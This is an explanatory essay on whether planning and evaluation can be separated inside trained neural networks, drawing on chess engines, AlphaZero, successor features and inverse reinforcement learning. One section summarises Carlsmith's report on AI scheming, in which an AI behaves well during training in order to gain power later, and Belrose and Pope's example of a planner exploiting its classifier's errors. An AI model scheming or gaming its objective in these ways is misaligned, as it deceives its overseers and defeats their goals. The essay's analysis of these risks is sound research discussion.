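# Whether search and evaluation can be cleanly separated in neural networks with distributed representations

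## Search and evaluation in chess programs and in trained networks

Chess programs combine search and evaluation. Search generates possible sequences of moves and compares them before the program chooses a move. Evaluation assigns a position a number for how good it is for one of the players. Programs need both because they cannot search the game to its end. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that K options at each of N steps give K^N sequences. Chess has something like 10^47 positions. So a program searches some moves deep, stops, and evaluates the positions it has reached.

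In a hand-written chess program, search and evaluation are separate functions, so a programmer can rewrite one without changing the other. Plaat (2020), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, calls this the search-eval architecture and traces it back to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts millions of numbers together, and nobody assigns some of them to search and others to evaluation. The question is whether a network that plans still has a clean split, meaning a search part and an evaluation part that someone could describe, change or replace separately. This is hard to answer partly because it is unclear what would count as such a split.

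### A small game tree

In a simple example, a chess program has two legal moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program looks no further than these replies, so it has four positions to evaluate. The table gives each position's scores for material (the program's pieces minus the opponent's, counted in pawns) and for the safety of the program's king.

| Line of play | Material | King safety | Sum |
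|---|---|---|---|
| A, then reply 1 | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| A, then reply 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| B, then reply 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| B, then reply 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The simplest search procedure is minimax. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and it picks the move whose worst case is best. Suppose the program is choosing between moves A and B, and the evaluation function counts only material. The worst reply to A leaves a score of +1 and the worst reply to B leaves 0, so the program plays A. If the evaluation function instead returns the sum of material and king safety, the worst case becomes −1 after A and +1 after B, so the program plays B.

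Both times, the search took the smaller number in each pair and then the larger of the two results. Neither step refers to pawns or kings. The opponent's predicted reply to A also changed, from reply 2 to reply 1, although the code that predicts replies stayed the same.

The exchange also works in the other direction. Alpha-beta pruning is a faster search that skips lines which cannot affect the choice. With the material-only evaluation, it finds that A is worth +1, scores the first reply to B as 0, and stops, because B can then be worth at most 0 whatever the last position scores. It picks the same move after scoring three positions instead of four. According to Plaat, on a tree with a million end positions, it scores around a thousand in the best case.

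Plaat's example code has three moves with three replies each, and each final position stores two numbers, labelled "value" and "material". Changing one line of Python switches which number the evaluation function returns. The search picks the second move when the function returns "value" and the first when it returns "material".

Engine builders have made this swap in practice. For decades they wrote the evaluation by hand, as a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. *PAWN* (2026), a study of piece values, recounts how small, fast neural networks from computer shogi (Japanese chess) later brought learned evaluation into alpha-beta chess engines and made Stockfish the top engine again in 2020.

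Even in hand-written engines, though, search and evaluation are not completely separate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, whose search uses futility pruning: it skips moves on the assumption that the evaluation cannot change by more than a known amount. Other shortcuts rely on the values of captured pieces. Programmers wrote these facts about the evaluation into the search. If someone substituted an evaluation on a different scale, the engine would still run, but it would prune by the wrong margins.

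### What a network consists of

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Its input (here a chess position, written as a grid of numbers) passes through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by factors called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. The weights are fixed after training. The units' outputs for a given position are called its activations, and they change with every input.

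Training sets a network's weights by comparing its output with a target, working out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, making all those changes at once, and repeating this for many thousands of rounds. Nothing in this procedure reserves a unit for a concept. A network that encodes king safety will typically do so in a pattern over many units, each of which also takes part in the patterns for other things, perhaps pawn structure or the threat of a particular capture. This is called a distributed representation, and it is the main reason nobody can find the evaluation in a trained network the way one finds a function in a source file.

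In reinforcement learning, the training targets come from the results of the system's own actions. The system receives a reward (for a game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Two common quantities in this field are the policy, which assigns a probability to each available action, and the value, which is the result expected from a given situation.

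A network can output both move probabilities and an evaluation of the position. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained one with the usual layout. A shared trunk of fourteen blocks of layers processes the board, and small separate output parts, called heads, read its final activations. The policy head gives probabilities over an encoding of 1,880 moves, and the value head gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Errors in either output change the trunk's weights during training.

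### How AlphaZero learns

Silver, Hubert and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. They gave it the rules but no human games. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero learned Go in nearly the same way, and Braun's program and the open-source Leela Chess Zero also use this approach. To choose a move, such a program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions by running several hundred simulations (800 during AlphaZero's training).

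1. The search code starts at the current position and walks down the tree it has built so far. At each position $s$ it follows the move $a$ with the highest $Q(s,a)+U(s,a)$. Here $Q$ is the average score that earlier simulations found after that move, and $U$ is a bonus for moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has rarely tried.
2. When the walk reaches a position that is new to the tree, the code calls the network once. The policy head supplies a probability for each legal move there, and the value head supplies a score.
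3. The code carries that score back up the path and updates $Q$ and the visit count of every move along it, reversing the sign at each step because the players alternate.

Braun gives the bonus as

$$U(s,a)=c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $P$ is the policy head's probability, $N(s)$ the number of visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ the number of visits to the move, and $c$ a constant that Braun sets to 1.5. Some made-up numbers show what it does. Let the policy head give move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After ten simulations A has eight visits and an average score of −0.1, and B has two visits and an average of +0.2. The bonus comes to 0.42 for A and 0.32 for B, which makes the totals 0.32 and 0.52. The next simulation goes to B, against the network's first guess.

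After the last simulation the visit counts, as proportions, form a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$. During training the program draws its move from $\pi$, and so plays both sides of a game to the end, with result $z$ (−1, 0 or +1 from the point of view of the player to move). Each position in the game then becomes a training example, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

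The first term pulls the value head's score $v$ towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy head's probabilities $p$ towards the visit counts, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the next round of searches. This works because the search usually picks better moves than the raw network does. In Braun's illustration, the network at first favours a move that wins a pawn. The search finds a dangerous reply and directs its visits to a safer move, and those visits become the policy head's target.

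In this design, Braun wrote the search as ordinary C++ code outside the network. The code holds the rules of chess, the tree and the visit counts, and calls the network only on single positions. Raising the number of simulations from 100 to 100,000 requires no change to the network's weights. The complete program therefore has a boundary between search and evaluation much like that of the hand-written engine, but the network's policy head also steers the search, and the network was trained to imitate earlier searches.

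### With the external search switched off

Because of that imitation, the program still plays well if it skips the tree and plays whichever move the policy head rates highest. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. They come from three separate sets of opponents, so they can be compared only within a row or between AlphaZero and Leela.

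| Network | Game | Policy head alone | With search | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero | chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero (2024) | chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| Braun's network | chess | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations |

The AlphaGo Zero figures come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. In the same tournament, AlphaGo Fan, which used tree search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144. AlphaGo Zero's network came within 90 points of that rating without search. The AlphaZero and Leela rows come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024).

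External search still adds a lot, from about 570 points to over 2,100 in these rows. But the networks have improved since 2024. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network, BT4, which won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100 while running once per move. The "grandmaster" label is somewhat doubtful. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid it in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because such labels rest on online blitz games or matches between engines, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. They cite one searchless network rated 2,895 against humans in online blitz but 2,299 in a tournament of engines. "Strong master" seems safe enough, and that is already a high level of play for a single pass through a fixed set of layers.

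Memory of past positions cannot fully explain what the network computes during that pass. Ruoss and colleagues trained their own searchless network on evaluations from Stockfish, and they note that nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. They infer that the network has learned to approximate Stockfish's search-based scoring. That doesn't settle whether it searches, because a network could generalise to new positions by recognising features that tend to go with good moves, without comparing possible futures. It could also compute something about later moves inside its layers, and there is some evidence of such learned look-ahead in Leela's networks. BT4 has 15 layers, so any computation of that kind has to fit into 15 steps.

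If a network does plan in this way, the boundary in the AlphaZero design no longer separates search from evaluation, because the planning happens inside the network, in units that may also help score positions. One can still ask whether the two are separate there, but "separate" can mean several things when there are no distinct search and evaluation functions.

Whether search and evaluation can be separated matters to anyone who wants to change the goals of a capable system. Reversing the sign of every score in the hand-written program makes the same search look just as thoroughly for ways to lose. If a trained network's planning is separate from its values in that sense, a developer could replace a bad goal and keep the planning ability, and someone with worse intentions could give a harmless system a harmful goal. If the two are not separate, training that corrects the values may damage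 the planning, and training that improves the planning may unintentionally shift the values.

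## What it would mean for the two to be separate

A planning system can keep search and evaluation separate in at least five senses. In the definitions below, $x$ is a situation such as a chess position, $V$ is an evaluation, and $P$ is a planning procedure, which takes a situation and an evaluation and returns an action that leads to a high score.

1. Separate parts: every weight and unit that does one of the two jobs does only that one.
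2. Separate variables: from the network's activations one can compute a quantity that gives the score and another that gives the future moves under comparison. In ordinary situations either can vary while the other stays the same. Both may occupy the same units.
3. Causal independence: if someone changes or disables one of the two, the other still works by the same rule. Search takes scores as its input, so new scores should change its choice, but the way it turns scores into a choice must stay the same.
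4. Exchange: someone can replace $V$ with a different evaluation $V'$, and the system then acts as $P(x,V')$ without further training.
5. Two-part description: there is some $P$ and some $V$ for which $P(x,V)$ matches the system's action in every situation. Nothing inside the system has to correspond to either.

The minimax program from the small game tree is separate in all five senses. A claim of exchange should specify which evaluation functions it covers, because plain minimax accepts any function that returns a number, while the 2016 Stockfish needs one that suits its pruning margins.

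If search and evaluation happen in separate parts of a network, their variables are also separate, because the evaluation part outputs the score. But the variables can be separate even when the parts are not. Suppose a network encodes a position's score $v$ and the strength $m$ of a predicted reply in two activations, $a=v+m$ and $b=v-m$. With $v=4$ and $m=1$, the activations are 5 and 3. Anyone who knows the code can recover $v=(a+b)/2$ and $m=(a-b)/2$, but each activation depends on both variables.

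If someone raises $v$ to 6, the activations become 7 and 5, and the recovered $m$ is still 1, so the two variables are also causally independent within this range. But suppose someone sets $v$ to −1, lower than in any position the network normally processes. The activations would be 0 and −2, but the common rule that replaces negative results with zero makes both 0. The recovered $m$ is then 0, so changing the score has erased the predicted reply. Both variables can be read perfectly on ordinary positions, but they are not independent under a large enough change.

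An evaluation can be replaceable without being separate from the search. A chess engine might evaluate a position by counting the available moves, using the list its search has already generated. A programmer could replace this with a count of material, and the engine would then search for moves that win material. But in the original engine, search and evaluation share the move-generating code, so a bug that drops knight moves would change both the search and the position's score.

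### The goal slot and its critics

Much of the argument about dangerous AI assumes something close to exchange. Joe Carlsmith describes this assumption in *Scheming AIs* (2023), his report on whether an AI might behave well during training in order to gain power later. In this picture, an AI's cognition divides into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine". The engine includes a model of the world and the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or working out which actions would achieve a given end. Training could change the goal in the slot, and the unchanged engine would start working towards the new goal.

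Carlsmith doubts that trained networks will be this tidy. He calls a system "clean" if its cognition factors into a goal and an engine, and "messy" if its goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger. In a messy system it is hard to tell final goals from means, skills or beliefs. He says he isn't fully clear on the distinction himself, and he treats it as a spectrum with humans somewhere in the middle. People can often do a decent job on an arbitrary new task the first time they try it, which suggests an engine that accepts new goals. But a bond trader with well-trained instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, and those instincts would go wrong in the cryptocurrency market.

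Carlsmith's example of values mixed with abilities is about two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal-rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal charities, and Fred loves doing the work efficiently. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob would handle the animals less roughly and feel horror and disgust. Bob's compassion belongs to his values and also affects how he works, so giving him a new aim while leaving his skills unchanged would not make him into Fred. This is an intuition about people, and Carlsmith notes that spies and many others work well for purposes they keep to themselves. But if AI systems are like Bob, training could not turn one goal into another with a small adjustment, because it would also have to change tastes, habits and patterns of attention.

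Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further and reject the idea of a goal slot. They use "goal realism" for the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour and explain it. They defend "goal reductionism" instead, the view that talk of goals is a way to classify patterns of behaviour. On this view, the AI learns many heuristics for different contexts, and humans may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal.

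They argue partly from efficiency, quoting Beren Millidge's point that a system with a fully exchangeable goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal, in case another goal needs it, and forgo shortcuts that work for only one goal. Carlsmith describes much the same pressure, but adds that varied tasks push the other way, towards explicit reasoning that adapts to new circumstances. So the disagreement here is largely about how varied the tasks of advanced systems will be. Given Millidge's point, a network trained on a single game is unlikely to develop a fully exchangeable goal by default.

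Belrose and Pope also describe a hospital planning system with an explicit internal objective. A language model proposes $N$ plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a small $N$, the result depends mostly on what the language model tends to propose. With a very large $N$, the system would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. In both cases, "minimise lawsuits" is a poor description of what the system does.

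That is a good argument against inferring a system's goal from the label on one of its components. It does not count against separation, because this system has separate parts, and a programmer could replace the classifier in an afternoon. The effect of replacing it is limited, though, because a new classifier can only choose among the plans that the language model proposes.

Their most general argument is that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario, which suggests that behaviour is more basic than goals. Even if that is right about goals, it doesn't apply to the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Two systems can act identically in every situation even though only one has an evaluation that a programmer can replace. Belrose later called the attack on goal realism "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who resist the essay's main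 claim, which is about how to assign probabilities.

### Separation by degree

If the clean and messy cases are ends of a spectrum, it helps to be able to say where a system lies on it. Herbert Simon offered one way to do this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible.

His illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. Several hours later the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. Several days later the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run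 it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow what happens.

To make this exact, Simon builds a matrix of the rates $r_{ij}$ at which heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$ per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large rates form square blocks along the diagonal, and no rate outside the blocks exceeds some small number $\varepsilon$. How many systems qualify depends on how small $\varepsilon$ has to be. In chemistry, for example, covalent bonds have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds about 10, so a threshold just under the covalent strength divides matter into molecules. A threshold below 10 would group hydrogen-bonded molecules into larger units.

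Whether search and evaluation are separate depends on how much influence between them is tolerable and over what period it is measured. While AlphaZero chooses a move, for example, its search code and value head affect each other only through the scores that pass between them. But over the course of training they shape each other, because the network learns from games that the search has played.

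Simon's scheme carries over to neural networks with one serious complication, which is that a small $\varepsilon$ on the connections does not guarantee a small effect on the computation. Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, calls the assumption of near-decomposability a little optimistic, because the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. He suggests that complex systems may be decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. The two-unit code behaves this way, since changing the score from 4 to 6 has no effect on the predicted reply, but changing it to −1 wipes the reply out.

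### A split that is exact and still fails

Reinforcement learning has a well-studied case where the split between predictions and values is exact, and exchange still fails. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which describes a state by the states that tend to follow it. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, generalised it. They write the reward for a step as a weighted sum of features, $r=\phi^{\top}w$. The vector $\phi$ records what happened in that step, such as which objects the agent picked up, and $w$ records how much each feature is worth.

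The value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. A discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because $w$ is the same at every step, it comes out of the sum:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=E^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^{i}\phi_{t+1+i}\Big]^{\top}w=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}w.$$

The vector $\psi$ holds the successor features, which are the expected future amounts of each feature. The agent compares one future for each available action, which is a minimal kind of search, and all its values are in $w$. Barreto and colleagues call the representation modular and note that only $w$ has to be relearned when the rewards change.

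The superscript $\pi$ causes the difficulty. Suppose an agent starts in state 1, where it can take a coin and move to state 3, which ends the task, or walk to state 2. In state 2 it can take an apple or a pear, and either choice leads to state 3. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the features count coins, apples and pears, in that order. During training a coin is worth 1, an apple 2 and a pear 0, so the agent learns to walk to state 2 and take the apple. The rewards then change so that an apple is worth 0 and a pear is worth 3.

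| Choice | $\psi$ under the learned policy | Value at old prices (1, 2, 0) | Value at new prices (1, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: take the coin | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| State 1: walk on | (0, 0.9, 0) | 1.8 | 0 |
| State 2: take the apple | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| State 2: take the pear | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 |

With the new $w$ and the stored $\psi$, the agent in state 1 compares 1 for the coin with 0 for walking on, and takes the coin. The best plan is to walk on and take the pear, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The agent would choose the pear if it reached state 2, but the stored prediction for walking on is based on taking the apple there, and the new $w$ only changes how that old behaviour is scored.

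Causal independence holds in this example, since changing $w$ leaves $\psi$ exactly as it was. This is a problem because the old prices shaped the policy and the policy shaped $\psi$, so $\psi$ still carries a trace of the old evaluation when it is supposed to contain only predictions. *Reward Bases* gives the value of whole states as $V=(I+\gamma T+\gamma^{2}T^{2}+\cdots)\,r$, where $T$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy. Each further power of $T$ applies the same policy for one more step.

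A smaller change may cause no problem. If the price of an apple falls only to 1, walking on is worth 0.9 and the coin is worth 1, so the agent correctly switches to the coin at once. More generally, Piray and Daw (2021) state in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* that the stored predictions help with replanning only when the new policy stays similar to the old one.

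To recover the best plan, the agent has to recompute $\psi$ for its revised choices, the coin in state 1 and the pear in state 2. Walking on then has the successor features (0, 0, 0.9) and a value of 2.7, so the agent walks on instead of taking the coin. One round is enough here, but larger problems need many. The calculation also needs a transition model, a record of which state follows from which action, and $\psi$ has already merged that record with the policy. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) explains that the successor representation therefore cannot handle many tasks in which the consequences of actions change. If someone locks the door between states 1 and 2, the stored $\psi$ still assigns walking on a value of 1.8 at the old prices.

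To address the dependence on the policy, Barreto and colleagues store successor features for several policies and give each action its highest value under any of those policies. If the agent had once learned to collect pears, it would have (0, 0, 0.9) stored and would walk on immediately. They tested this on 250 navigation tasks in four simulated rooms, with new rewards every 20,000 steps. The agent earned more than twice the average return of another method that reuses old policies.

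They also prove a bound on the loss. For a new task with weights $w$ and stored tasks with weights $w_j$, the value of the agent's policy falls short of the best by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\Big),$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest length of a feature vector and $\epsilon$ is the error in the stored values. With the apple task as the only stored one, this comes to about 72 in the example, where nothing pays more than 3. The guarantee has force only when the new weights are very close to ones that the agent has met before.

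Piray and Daw instead change the problem by penalising the agent for departing from a fixed default policy, such as choosing at random, and they store predictions under that policy. The best values are then given by a single linear formula, $\exp(v^{*})=MP\exp(r)$. Here $r$ holds the rewards at the possible end states, $P$ the probabilities of reaching them from the other states, and $M$ a map of how close those other states are to one another under the default policy. $M$ stays the same when the goals change. In simulations on a decision tree seven levels deep, with random costs, the method came close to the best possible result. It is biased towards the default behaviour, but the modeller can make this bias as small as desired. So stored predictions can support exchange, provided that the policy behind them was not tuned to one goal.

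### Lookup tables and memorised search

Suppose a programmer runs a minimax program that evaluates positions by material count on every position of a small game, writes the chosen moves in a table, and deletes the program. The table plays identically, so the description "minimax with a material count" fits its play perfectly. But it contains no scores or lines of play, and has no separate search or evaluation to intervene on or replace. To make it play for king safety as well, someone would have to run the search again and rewrite the entries.

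In the table, search and evaluation are separate only in the sense that they can be described as two parts. The table, the two-unit code and the successor features together distinguish every pair of senses of "separate".

| Holds | Fails | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Separate variables | Separate parts | Two-unit code |
| Causal independence | Separate parts | Two-unit code, small changes to the score |
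| Separate variables | Causal independence | Two-unit code, large changes to the score |
| Separate parts, separate variables, causal independence | Exchange | Successor features with new prices |
| Two-part description | Each of the other four | Table of moves |

A table might also store a value for every action in every state, which is closer to what learning systems do. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) contrasts such "model-free" methods, which keep pre-computed values, with "model-based" ones, which compute values from scratch. A table of values does contain scores that can be read and changed, but each score already includes the consequences of later choices, so it is the result of planning for one particular goal.

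Animal experiments have long used exchange to test for this. Russek and colleagues trace the logic to Edward Tolman's studies of rats in mazes. In one version, an animal explores a maze and then learns where food is, and the experimenter watches whether it takes the shortest path there on the first attempt. An agent that computes values from a model of the maze can do this, but one with only stored values first has to travel the route and update the values along the way. Russek and colleagues stress that the predicted difference is categorical, not a matter of learning speed. But agents that use successor features also pass many tests of this kind, so success on one changed reward does not prove that an agent plans afresh.

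A neural network that has memorised the results of a search resembles these tables, except that its entries share weights. In the small game tree, minimax on material gives move A a value of +1 and move B a value of 0. A network that has learned to output these numbers need not contain any information about the king's safety in the four final positions, which is required to work out the correct new values, −1 and +1. A developer would have to search again with the new evaluation, outside the network, and train the network on the results. Changing a single entry is also harder than in a table, because adjusting the weights for one position changes the outputs for others.

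Simon noted that when a new problem resembles an old one, retrying the paths that led to the earlier solution reduces or eliminates trial-and-error search. A chess network that sometimes reused stored solutions in this way and sometimes compared possible futures would be partly a lookup table and partly a planner, and how separate its search and evaluation were could differ from one position to the next.

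AlphaZero's value head, the output that looks most like a pure evaluation, has the same problem. It learned from the program's own games, so its score for a position depends on how the program would continue, just as $\psi$ depends on the agent's later choices. An attacking position might score highly only because this program can finish the attack. A developer who transferred the evaluation to a different search would also transfer some of the original program's playing tendencies.

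A network that has memorised good moves for certain positions can play the same moves there as a network that really searches, and there are proofs that behaviour alone often cannot determine how a system divides into a planner and an evaluation. Retargeting experiments attempt to replace the evaluation inside a network. If someone could do this to both networks, the one that searches would look for moves that are good by the new evaluation, while the other would keep playing the moves that were good by the old one.

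## What can be learned from behaviour alone

AI researchers often use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what someone wants from what they do. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour. The usual methods assume that the person acts optimally, perhaps with random noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption and ask what an observer could still infer. They write about people, but the proofs use nothing specific to humans and so also apply to a trained network.

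In this setup, the observer knows how the environment works and knows the agent's whole policy $\pi$, so further observation would add nothing. The policy picks a single action in each state. The observer tries to split it into a reward function $R$, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, and a planner $p$. A planner is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the policy if $p(R)=\pi$. Such a pair separates the policy only in the weakest sense, by describing it in two parts.

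Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner returns the policy whatever the reward is.

### Five explanations of one routine

Suppose a woman alternates between two states, evening and morning, whatever she does. In the evening she can stay up or go to bed, and in the morning she can get up or sleep in. She always stays up and always gets up. All five rows of this table fit her behaviour perfectly.

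| Planner | Stay up | Go to bed | Get up | Sleep in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows her routine whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Rational | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weak-willed: takes the lower reward in the evening, the higher in the morning | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

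Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Anyone can build them mechanically from any policy. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair reverses both the reward and the planner, so the reversals cancel out. The last two rows are explanations her friends might actually give, and they have different implications for whether a friend should phone her at eleven and tell her to go to bed.

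Suppose the observer considers ten reward functions and the woman has four possible policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, so there are $4^{10}$ planners, about a million. For any given reward function, exactly a quarter of them produce her actual routine. An observer who starts out considering all planners equally likely will therefore find each reward function just as likely after watching her as before.

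Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Two different reward functions may make the same actions optimal in one environment, but an observer can often tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in several environments. Neither point helps here, because the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

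### Why the simplest pair doesn't help

The natural response is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Given the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the policy, a few lines of code produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn that policy into a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy, or into a reward that gives 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 otherwise. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant $c$ longer than the simplest pair.

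If $(p,R)$ is the pair that people would recognise as right, then $(-p,-R)$ fits the behaviour equally well, where $-p$ is the planner that flips the sign of its input and then applies $p$. The complexities of the two pairs differ by at most $c$, so simplicity is little help in distinguishing a person's values from their exact opposite.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can express the conversions in short programs. Someone could invent a language in which the program "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs a million-character program. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language, but this one looks like cheating, since its inventor would need to know the correct pair first.

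Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the correct pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture. Their main reason is that a correct pair has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct pair would have to account for these differences, whereas in the indifferent and greedy pairs nobody ever makes a mistake. They add that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so the policy itself probably does not contain this information.

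This is the weakest step, because a long description of human values may still be part of the shortest description of human behaviour. If people's actions do come from something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for the policy might run those two parts. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to include that program. Similarly, physicists don't give up on simplicity just because "The universe started empty, and the laws list everything that then happened" fits all the data. The objection seems right for the complete AlphaZero program, because the shortest description of its moves is probably a search that uses a network's scores.

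But the objection doesn't rule out the reversed pair. That pair might need a few extra symbols, and a strict simplicity rule would then reject it, but which of the two is shorter depends on whether the language treats maximising a reward or minimising a cost as the basic operation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the same authors, also answers the comparison with physics. If two theories make identical predictions for all possible data, it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. With preferences it does matter, because an assistant that has the reward backwards will work against the person.

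Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent pair is still as simple as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows an explanation that treats the woman as indifferent in the evening and greedy in the morning, which spreads the complexity over both parts.

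Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no observation can supply them. A common one is noisy rationality, where the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If the woman stays up nine evenings in ten, this assumption implies that staying up is worth $\ln 9\approx 2.2$ more to her than going to bed. If she regrets it every time, a year of further data will only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. People do often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which on Armstrong and Mindermann's account means that humans already share assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

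### Recovering a model of the world

Behaviour reveals much more when the observer can choose the agent's goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that take a goal as input. A goal might be "eventually reach the kitchen" or "be in the kitchen at the next step", and the observer can chain such goals into sequences or join sequences with "or". The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

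Their theorem has conditions on both the environment and the agent. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules must not change, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and must not act at random. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $q$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. Then the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat q$ with

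$$|\hat q-q|\le\sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Estimates of this kind for every state and action make up a transition model, which Richens and colleagues call a world model.

The recovery works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a self-closing door that opens on 30% of pushes, a number the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter gives the robot the goal of either turning left first and then having the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or turning right first and then having it open more than $k$ times. The robot's first turn shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely.

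| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |

The switch comes at $k=3$, so the estimate is 3/10. The experimenter never has to see the robot push the door. If the robot is sloppier, with $\delta=0.5$, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives estimates between 0.2 and 0.4. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, and the bound then allows an error of about 0.2. With a hundred pushes, the allowed error falls to about 0.065.

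The behaviour of an agent that is competent only at immediate goals reveals nothing about transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing such an agent whose policy is optimal whatever those probabilities are. Even a good long-horizon agent may know little about rare events, because the error in estimating a very small transition probability $q$ can be large compared with $q$.

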